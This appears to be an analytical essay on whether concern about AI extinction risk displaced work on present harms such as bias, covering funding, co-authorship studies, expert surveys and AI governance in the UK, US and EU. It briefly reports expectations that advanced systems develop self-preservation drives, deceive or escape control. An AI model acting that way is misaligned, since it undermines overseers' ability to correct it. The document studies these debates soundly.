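These sums are rough. Manifund warns of some double counting, and Coefficient's expected $1 billion for 2026 covers catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation, listed at $250 million, also funds work on AI's effects on young people, a present harm by most definitions. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses a stricter definition of AI safety and puts the 2025 total at only $220 million.

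The largest comparable commitment on the other side comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that has pledged $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). Early grants in 2026 included $500,000 each for nine organisations, among them the AI Now Institute and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, according to Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026). In September, Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for another $10 million for community projects on education, work and the arts.

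| Funding | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| AI safety in 2025, strict definition | $220 million |
| AI safety in 2025, Manifund's list | $566 million |
| AI safety expected in 2026, Manifund's list | $1,850 million |
| Humanity AI, average over five years | $100 million |

Critics are right that AI safety has more money than work on present harms, even allowing for what foundations spend on that work beyond Humanity AI. But the gap does not show that AI safety took money away from that work, which its donors probably would not have funded otherwise. Coefficient draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and funds about a dozen causes. If it stopped funding AI safety, it might well spend the money on malaria or animal welfare.

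Funding for work on present harms has also grown alongside safety funding. Ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for such work in November 2023, without a timetable, and Humanity AI's pledge is larger. The totals don't show whether talk of extinction reduced this funding or increased it by helping persuade the foundations that AI mattered.

### How to test the priorities of officials

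Critics in 2023 mostly worried about distraction in institutions, which could happen even if every voter stayed worried about bias. Freire and colleagues make a similar distinction, reading the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but treating the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. They also cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

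When the Zurich results came out in 2025, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, said he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also did not think institutions had become distracted, because the two coalitions had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order. This is an informed judgement about a few policies, and the laws themselves offer more evidence.

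Schiff, in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared how the American public and federal policymakers discussed AI over time. Policymakers' attention to AI followed the public's, but only when the public was discussing AI's economic side. The public had no special influence on how much attention policymakers paid to ethics. An experiment showing that voters still care about bias is therefore weak evidence of what Congress will do.

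Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, ran an experiment on American state legislative offices. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 offices in late 2021. They varied whether each email contained a story, expert information or only an introduction to the think tank, and whether it emphasized economic competition or ethics. They measured engagement by counting clicks on further material and webinar registrations. Stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information by 28 percent, compared with the introduction alone.

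*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports an experiment in which legislators responded equally to emails about ethical and economic issues in AI. One of the stories used was the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom facial recognition had misidentified. The result suggests that present harms can attract as much attention as another subject, but that subject was economic competition, not extinction. Each office also received only one kind of message, so the experiment could not show whether attention to one subject reduces attention to the other.

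A small change to this design would test the distraction argument. Researchers could randomly assign each office to receive an email about extinction, biased software, both, or only the sender. A week later, every office would receive a link to a written guide on bias and invitations to two briefings held at the same hour, one on extinction and one on bias. The offices' choice of briefing would show whether the email changed which subject they put first, and their use of the guide would show whether their interest in bias fell. The extinction email would have distracted offices from bias if they opened the guide less often than offices that had read only about the sender, and increased their interest in bias if they opened it more often.

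If 10 percent of offices open the guide after the neutral email and each of the four groups contains 1,825 offices, the experiment would have about a 90 percent chance of detecting a drop to 7 percent in another group. Opening a guide doesn't show that an office will support legislation, so the researchers should also track which hearings and bills the offices support over the next two years. Offices in the same legislature talk to each other, which could make differences between groups harder to detect. Assigning whole states to one message would avoid this but leave far fewer independent cases.

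A questionnaire could ask legislators how they would divide ten hours of committee time. *How New Issues Become Polarized* used answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states, so some will take part. But a sample of that size, split into two groups, would reliably detect only a large effect, about half a standard deviation or more.

There are too few funders for an experiment of this kind. Researchers could instead track how foundations that supported both kinds of work before the 2023 statements divided their grants afterwards. Because interest in AI was rising everywhere, they would need to compare these foundations with similar ones that had little contact with the extinction debate. Even a comparison like this would, for laboratories, require companies to publish how many staff and how much computing power they assign to each kind of risk.

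## Measurements of the divide between researchers

Aaronson jokingly described AI ethics and AI safety as two communities that despise each other. Several research teams have since tried to measure the separation by recording who writes papers with whom, sorting papers by subject, or asking researchers what they believe. Their results give some idea of how separately the two groups work, though none of the teams measured whether the groups despise each other.

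### A network of six authors

In a co-authorship network, each researcher is a point, and a tie joins two researchers who have written a paper together. Homophily is the share of ties that join members of the same group.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl mostly work on AI safety, while Dina, Eve and Femi mostly work on AI ethics. The three safety researchers have all written papers with each other. Eve has written papers with Dina and with Femi, and Carl has written one with Dina. Five of these six ties are within a group, so homophily is 5/6, or 83 percent.

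Ties within the group make up three of the safety researchers' four ties (75 percent) and two of the ethics researchers' three (67 percent). Both figures are lower than the overall one because the tie between Carl and Dina counts against each group but appears only once in the overall total.

The baseline for these percentages is 40 percent. If someone assigned the six labels at random and kept the same ties, any given tie would join two people with the same label that often, because only two of the five people Ana could have written with share her label.

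Ana is four steps away from Femi in the network, connected through Carl, Dina and Eve. Every path between the groups runs through both Carl and Dina, so the groups would lose contact if either of them left.

### Twelve conferences

Roytburg and Miller built a network like this in December 2025. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT and the largest meetings on machine learning and language technology. They searched these papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", which left 11,831 papers, many of them irrelevant. A language model then picked out the 6,442 whose main topic was safety or ethics. Two people checked 120 of its decisions and agreed with 91 and 94 percent of them.

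Each paper's score was its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. Papers that scored 1 were classed as pure safety, those that scored 0 as pure ethics, and those in between as mixed. Fewer than 10 percent were mixed, and the rest were split almost evenly between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together. They excluded authors with only one paper, who made up 78 percent of the total, leaving 4,564.

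Homophily in this network was 83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. The study also measured the share of pairs that could reach each other within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

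In the real network, 16.9 percent of cross-group pairs (one safety researcher and one ethics researcher) were linked within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the group labels. The two communities are further apart than they would be by chance. But within five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be linked to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Part of the distance comes from ethics researchers being loosely connected to one another, perhaps because they write in smaller teams. At seven steps, the gap between cross-group pairs and the average for pairs within a group is no longer statistically significant.

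Roytburg and Miller also concluded that a few people connect the two communities. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 52.9 percent, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with safety or ethics. In almost any network of scientists, a few prolific authors with many collaborators lie on a large share of the shortest paths.

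The same problem affects their claim that the connection is fragile. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths running through the top 1 percent fell to zero. It also fell to zero with shuffled labels, probably because the 46 people in the top 1 percent were among the 100 removed.

### The authors in the middle

Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51 percent are mixed, 27 percent are pure safety and 22 percent are pure ethics. The homophily figure depends heavily on how the mixed authors are treated.

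In the six-author example, Carl and Dina wrote a paper together, so they cannot both be pure under Roytburg and Miller's scoring. If the paper contains only safety keywords, Dina is mixed, and if it contains only ethics keywords, Carl is mixed. Suppose it contains both, so that both authors are mixed.

| Treatment of Carl and Dina | Ties counted | Ties within a group | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
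| Assign each to the side where they do most of their work | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Treat "mixed" as a third group | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Leave both out | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The published percentages are consistent only if the calculation sorted authors into two groups, safety and ethics. If 73.5 percent of safety researchers' ties are to each other, there are 2.77 of those ties for every cross-group tie. The 68.2 percent figure for ethics researchers gives 2.14. Overall homophily is then (2.77 + 2.14)/(2.77 + 2.14 + 1), which matches the reported 83.1 percent. Leaving out mixed authors, who have worked on both fields, would have given 100 percent, because a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot share a paper. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned at least some mixed authors to a side, though they do not explain how. They write that more than four in five collaborations join authors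 "exclusively focused" on one field, which is too strong if many of those authors are mixed.

The scoring also builds in some homophily. A joint paper full of safety keywords pushes each co-author's score towards safety, so co-authors tend to get the same label. Shuffling the labels removes this link, which makes the real network look more divided by comparison. A fairer test would compare each pair of co-authors using labels based only on papers they wrote without each other.

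Roytburg and Miller compared their network only with random ones. Researchers in any two specialties write together less often than they would by chance, since someone who works on translation has little reason to write with someone who works on robot arms. Without figures for other pairs of specialties, nobody can tell whether safety and ethics are unusually separate. The network is good evidence that the communities are distinct, but weaker evidence for the "schism" that Roytburg and Miller describe.

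### Ten conferences, sorted by subject

In November 2026, Silva and Oduro published a count of papers by subject, regardless of who wrote them. They used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 into four classes based on their titles and abstracts: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, and everything else. A second pass removed papers that treated ethics or safety as a side note, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

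The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. The number of ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213, while their share stayed at about 5 to 7 percent. In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time.

The count is relevant to the distraction argument. Ethics research almost quadrupled during the years when safety research grew fastest, so safety did not stop it from growing. But at the seven conferences on machine learning and language, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025. The count cannot show whether those conferences would have accepted more ethics papers if there had been fewer on safety.

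The two communities publish at some of the same conferences. About two-thirds of the ethics papers and 97 percent of the safety papers appeared at the machine learning and language conferences. Only 63 safety papers appeared in six years at the three conferences devoted to ethics and society.

Silva and Oduro use a narrower definition of safety than Roytburg and Miller. They count research on keeping highly capable systems from escaping control, pursuing the wrong goals or helping people cause catastrophes, while Roytburg and Miller also count work on making ordinary models robust and explainable. Among the 4,317 papers that appear in both collections, Silva and Oduro classified 81.1 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27.3 percent of the safety papers as safety. The two studies therefore cover much the same ethics community but very different safety communities.

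### Race in safety papers

Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in their abstracts, and none name Black communities. Six of the eight mention race only as an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one describes a method for interpreting image generators and the other draws on Indigenous thought to discuss controlling artificial general intelligence.

Silva and Oduro's classification rules help produce this result. The rules assign each paper to one class and count research on social bias in language models as ethics unless it studies the bias mainly as a safety problem in advanced models. Several papers in the collection report that attempts to make models less toxic harmed speakers of African American English. These papers count as ethics, although developers would call those attempts safety measures. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the assignment of race research to ethics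 is "partly true by construction".

The result depends on how safety research is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the view that any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI is safety research. They find this view simple and appealing, but argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field. If it were right, nearly all the ethics papers that Silva and Oduro found would also be safety papers. An intermediate definition would add only the race-focused papers about language models and other generative systems, about 79 in total, to the safety group.

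| Papers counted as safety | Total | Mention race | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro's safety class | 2,182 | 8 | 0.4% |
| The same, plus race-focused papers on generative models | about 2,260 | about 86 | about 4% |
| All their safety and ethics papers | 6,408 | 450 | 7% |

To guard against this problem, Silva and Oduro use three measures that they say do not depend on the class labels. But the first, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on which papers are labeled as safety.

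The second measure is the vocabulary researchers use. Only three of 254 papers focused on race describe the harm in the language of safety. The labels did not determine this wording, so it is better evidence of a division. The wording may partly reflect habit, since researchers who study discrimination have called it "bias" for years and may see no reason to change.

Third, conferences on ethics and society published 55 percent of the race-focused papers but only 2.5 percent of the whole collection. However, researchers founded FAccT partly to discuss discrimination, so an even spread of work on race would be odd.

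Passing mentions of race are a better test, because papers are classed by their main subject. Silva and Oduro's totals imply that about 190 ethics papers (4.5 percent) mention race only in passing, compared with six safety papers (0.3 percent). The classification rules do not easily explain why safety researchers so seldom mention race even in passing, though they can explain why almost no safety papers focus on it.

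Silva and Oduro also report that only 11 percent of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts. This comparison is less fair than it looks, because they did not treat catastrophic risk alone as a mention of harm, so the 11 percent could leave out papers on preventing human extinction.

Roytburg and Miller found that nearly 94 percent of safety papers rely on automatic measurements, such as a model's score on a standard test, compared with 69 percent of ethics papers. About 10 percent of ethics papers study people directly and 5 percent audit a system, compared with 1.1 and 0.4 percent of safety papers. A researcher trained to interview rejected applicants and one trained to analyse a network's internal activity would have trouble writing a paper together even if they worried about the same harm. Roytburg and Miller consider the barriers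 between the fields more social and institutional than intellectual, but this difference in methods is at least partly intellectual.

### Shared subjects

Two reviews of the research itself find more common ground. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) grouped 383 safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, by the risks they addressed. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as mislabelled images or data unlike anything in the training set. The smallest concerned undesirable behaviour and included a few theoretical papers on existential risk. The review concluded that AI safety continues the engineering tradition of making aircraft and medicines safe, and that people can work in it without accepting predictions of extinction.

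Their search terms made this result more likely. They looked for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that cope with messy data. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints, company research and forum posts, where people worried about extinction often publish. The review is good evidence that many researchers use "safety" for everyday engineering problems, such as mislabelled photographs. It provides little evidence about the people AI ethics researchers were criticising in 2023, few of whom were worried about such problems.

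Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a more balanced collection in their next study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They compared 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, most of which they gathered from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Unlike Silva and Oduro, they allowed each paper up to three categories of risk, from either field's list. One of the researchers assigned the categories, reading only each paper's title and abstract.

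Some subjects appeared almost entirely on one side. Ethics researchers wrote about software that manages workers and about people's right to challenge automated decisions, while safety researchers wrote about self-improving systems and about outsiders tampering with a system's reward signals. But both groups often wrote about seven kinds of risk, including unreliable tests, undocumented training data, weak governance and malicious use.

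Safety and ethics research overlapped prominently in work on explaining what models do, though researchers on the two sides wanted explanations for different reasons. An ethics researcher might ask whether an explanation tells a rejected loan applicant what she could change to be approved, while a safety researcher might examine a network's internal activity for signs of deception. Roytburg and Miller name such work as a promising subject for collaboration, but they list "interpretability" among their safety keywords, and Silva and Oduro class research on how models represent information or reason as safety.

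The studies are harder to reconcile on whether the gap is closing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh converted each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. The two fields' abstracts grew more similar over the years, mainly because safety abstracts became more like the average ethics abstract. Silva and Oduro found little change in how often safety abstracts mention social harm. The share in their sample was 10.6 percent in 2020–2022 and 11.3 percent in 2023–2025.

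Both results can be right. Ethics and safety researchers now study many of the same chatbots, which would make their abstracts more alike even if they asked different questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that authors may be using AI writing tools that make prose more uniform. The rising similarity between abstracts is therefore weak evidence that the fields share more concerns.

### What researchers believe

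Co-authorship data can show that researchers work apart, but not why. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always switch off, and thought its catastrophic risks were overstated. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

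The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
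| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The first column deserves little weight. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey, and every average in the column is a multiple of one-seventh, so the column probably covers seven people. Only about 10 percent of the experts Field emailed replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more willing to answer.

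Seventy-seven percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both, so the respondents did not divide cleanly into believers and sceptics. People who held both views, like the large group of mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's network, are easy to miss in a dispute conducted through open letters.

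Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Worry about AI could also lead people to read more about it.

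Field's own experiment gives the explanation little support. Respondents read one of four passages, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of what years of study might do, but the result counts against the idea that people reject the arguments only because they haven't encountered them.

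Bristow and colleagues think the AI ethics and AI safety communities differ most deeply over whether uncontrollable AI is possible, but none of these studies tested that claim directly. Field did not sample AI ethics researchers as a group, but found a similar disagreement among machine learning researchers in general, so it is not limited to the dispute between ethics and safety.

Safety researchers also disagree among themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 safety experts a standard list of questions, including what the first human-level AI would look like. Their answers differed on important points more than outsiders might expect.

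### A community held together outside conferences

Sociologists and other scholars of technology have studied how people become AI safety researchers. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of her work. She joins a student club that reads *Superintelligence*, follows online forums about how to do the most good, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time, she uses the same forums to read papers about making the models safer.

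Ahmed and colleagues trace this path through four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes. Only the research papers show up directly in a co-authorship network. Two people may have had the same career adviser, read the same forecasts and won money from the same donor without writing a paper together, so the network may understate how closely connected people in AI safety are.

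The approach is well suited to explaining why members of a community find the same arguments persuasive. It can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, because Ahmed and colleagues did not study AI ethics in similar depth. Ethics researchers also have favourite texts, trusted institutions and shared moral commitments, and a comparable study of FAccT might describe them similarly.

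Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* raises a related concern from outside academia. People worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world and escaped some of the burdens of university research. They may also have lost some of its strengths, such as review by people who do not already share their assumptions.

### What the papers leave out

The conference papers rarely address what the two sides argue about in public. In Silva and Oduro's collection, only 28 safety papers, or 1.3 percent, concern controlling untrustworthy models, detecting deception, testing for dangerous capabilities or preventing biological attacks. Nearly three-quarters concern interpretability, provoking models into bad behaviour, or training them to behave well.

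Much of the missing safety work appears in company reports, preprints and forum posts. In their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to collect safety papers from laboratories and individuals because the field had no peer-reviewed conference of its own to match FAccT. They still left out blog posts, which usually lack the abstracts and other details their method needs. A large part of AI ethics is missing too, including work in law, philosophy and public policy that appears elsewhere.

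Roytburg and Miller point out that researchers can influence one another without writing papers together. Citations would capture some of that influence, but an author who attacks the other side in every paper could look very well connected to it in a citation network. Someone would have to read the sentences around each citation to tell whether it expresses agreement, ridicule or politeness.

These datasets also omit influential people who publish no research, such as foundation directors, company lobbyists and legislative staff. They help decide which risks receive money and legal attention, but a network of conference authors does not show whom they listen to.

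## Which risks governments wrote into laws and institutions

The critics of 2023 predicted that talk of extinction would distract governments, voters and newspapers. Governments leave clearer records than readers do, because officials have to write down what a summit will discuss, what an institute will test and what a company must do. If the critics were right, protection against present harms should have weakened most where officials took catastrophic risk most seriously. If the two kinds of rules grew together, the same governments should have adopted both. If party politics or pressure from business weakened the rules on bias, this should have happened even where governments did little about catastrophic risk.

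### The Bletchley summit and its successors

The UK government under Rishi Sunak held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit's purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best available at the time.

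Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged that people already encounter AI in housing, employment and the justice system, and they included fairness, bias mitigation and privacy among issues they called "critically important". Their agenda, however, dealt only with frontier risk. They agreed to build shared scientific evidence about it, develop policies in response and support an international research network, but on bias they only welcomed work under way elsewhere. They worried most about misuse and loss of control in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction.

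In an open letter to Sunak two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals called the event "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, helped coordinate the letter. The signatories wanted attention for workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers profiled by postcode, and people living under predictive policing. They also complained that the government had marginalised the communities AI affects while the companies building it helped shape the rules.

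The declaration partly supports this complaint, since it set out no programme of work on bias. But "existential" was an exaggeration, because most of the misuse governments feared would fall far short of extinction, and AI-assisted cyberattacks have since become common. The objection to the guest list is stronger because it does not depend on how likely any risk is.

In a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's opening day, Vice President Kamala Harris tried to widen the definition of safety (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity, then described an elderly man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake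 explicit photographs, and about the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

A man can die because he lost his health coverage, but that loss is not "existential" in the sense of ending the species, so Harris's speech doesn't help compare the two risks. A White House official told reporters that Harris wanted to define AI safety across the "full spectrum of risk", according to pool notes preserved by the American Presidency Project (2023). Under that definition, a single institution could be responsible for both bias and bioweapons. Harris announced such an institution, the US AI Safety Institute, in the same speech.

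Later summits moved away from Bletchley's agenda, and any dominance that catastrophic risk had over the meetings in 2023 ended within fifteen months. At Seoul in May 2024, governments still concentrated on frontier models. At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that covered jobs, energy use and market concentration. Britain and the United States declined to sign. Axios (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance told the audience the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". India hosted an AI Impact Summit a year later under the themes of people, planet and progress.

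### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute was set up to study both kinds of harm. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised research on risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The science department's policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023), listed four areas for early tests: AI's usefulness to people who want to cause harm, its effects on society, the strength of its safeguards, and loss of control. The tests of social effects would cover biased outputs and "systemic discrimination", partly using data from systems already in use.

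On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance spoke in Paris, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both remarks are hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which included work on discrimination, unless the institute had done little of that work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

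Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee. He said the department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination. But that challenge offered £400,000 in total when it opened in 2023, less than one percent of what the institute now spends in a year.

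A public body responsible for both kinds of harm stopped working on bias but kept working on loss of control, which is the closest any government came to the displacement critics had predicted. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves", and the AI Security Institute still lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas.

However, the new remit covered present harms as well as future ones. Kyle also set up a team to study criminal misuse, beginning with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and he named fraud as another concern. The institute kept subjects that police and intelligence agencies recognise as their business, whether present or future, and dropped discrimination. Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's message with Vance's. Vance had spoken only three days earlier, too late for his speech alone to have caused the change, but Britain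 may have been adjusting to a new American administration that had been in office for almost a month.

By October 2026, security dominated British AI policy. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) described plans for responding to serious incidents involving autonomous agents and for reporting near misses. Ministers were also considering whether a cybersecurity bill should cover loss of control. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control.

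In March 2025, *WIRED*'s "Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models" reported on new instructions to the US AI Safety Institute's outside research partners. The instructions no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and they gave priority to reducing ideological bias. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It continued to test models for risks involving cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons.

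The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November, an Associated Press report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), described a centre that had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. By then it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

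The federal government took some steps to address dangerous capabilities. A June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July, according to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). But CBS News' "White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden" found that the White House had not published the framework it finalised in August, so outsiders could not tell which harms officials were testing for. Fear of catastrophe probably had not displaced concern about bias in Washington, since the government had given its main testing centre neither more money nor a director.

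### International bodies

The Bletchley governments also commissioned a scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, from a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It covers only general-purpose AI, not the simpler programs that score defendants or screen tenants. But the first full edition, published in January 2025, had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, jobs and environmental damage as well as on weapons and loss of control.

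The February 2026 edition concentrated on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It kept chapters on the labour market and human autonomy but no longer had a separate section on bias. The writers had a reason to narrow the report, since other bodies already review the evidence on discrimination and few review the evidence on loss of control. But ministers who rely on it as their main summary of the science will now read less about discrimination than a year earlier.

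In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created an annual meeting of governments and a 40-member scientific panel with the wider brief of assessing AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year". Governments have yet to negotiate which risks the framework would cover, and those that signed both the Bletchley and Paris texts have already endorsed two quite different lists.

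### What frontier safety frameworks leave out

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks that explain which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The frameworks center on test results that require a developer to add specified safeguards before releasing a model, such as signs that the model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.

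Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks focus on the same risks: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no trigger for discrimination. Under such a framework, a company that found its model consistently gave Black users worse advice about housing or jobs would not have to delay the release.

They identify two exceptions. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. Cohere's customers could face lawsuits over biased decisions, which may explain why it manages bias alongside other risks. Neither exception shows that a company would withhold a biased model, since a mandatory review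 can end in approval.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework helps explain the omission. To qualify for tracking, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Discrimination is plausible and measurable, but employers discriminated long before language models existed, and the damage usually builds up through many separate decisions. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

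Silva and Oduro see such definitions as choices about whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. Developers can reply that they wrote the frameworks for damage that nobody could undo after release, and that they test for bias separately and publish the scores with new models. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because publishing a score doesn't commit a developer to anything, and developers rarely name a score that would stop them from selling a model. A company could promise not to offer a model for recruitment until the dialect gap that Törnberg measured in judgements of who was hireable fell below, say, five percentage points.

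The frameworks matter more now that some governments require them. Companies had already chosen to focus on the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control before American states began requiring them to publish their frameworks, and the state laws largely kept the same list of risks.

### The harms that trigger legal duties

The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of harm. For "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, it requires providers to manage risks, check training data for bias and make human oversight possible. It also bans some practices, including emotion recognition in most workplaces and schools. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

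Signatories to the code of practice for these models must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of them, but signatories must consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

The two parts of the Act now run on different timetables. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (August 2026). In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products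 such as medical devices. The AI Law Tracker lists the original law's date of 2 August 2026 for the Act's main obligations.

European protections for job applicants therefore take effect later than rules on catastrophic risks such as bioweapons. The Commission justified the delay by arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and that simpler rules would help European firms compete. It did not argue that catastrophic risk was more urgent, so its stated reasons don't suggest that concern about catastrophic risk displaced concern about job applicants.

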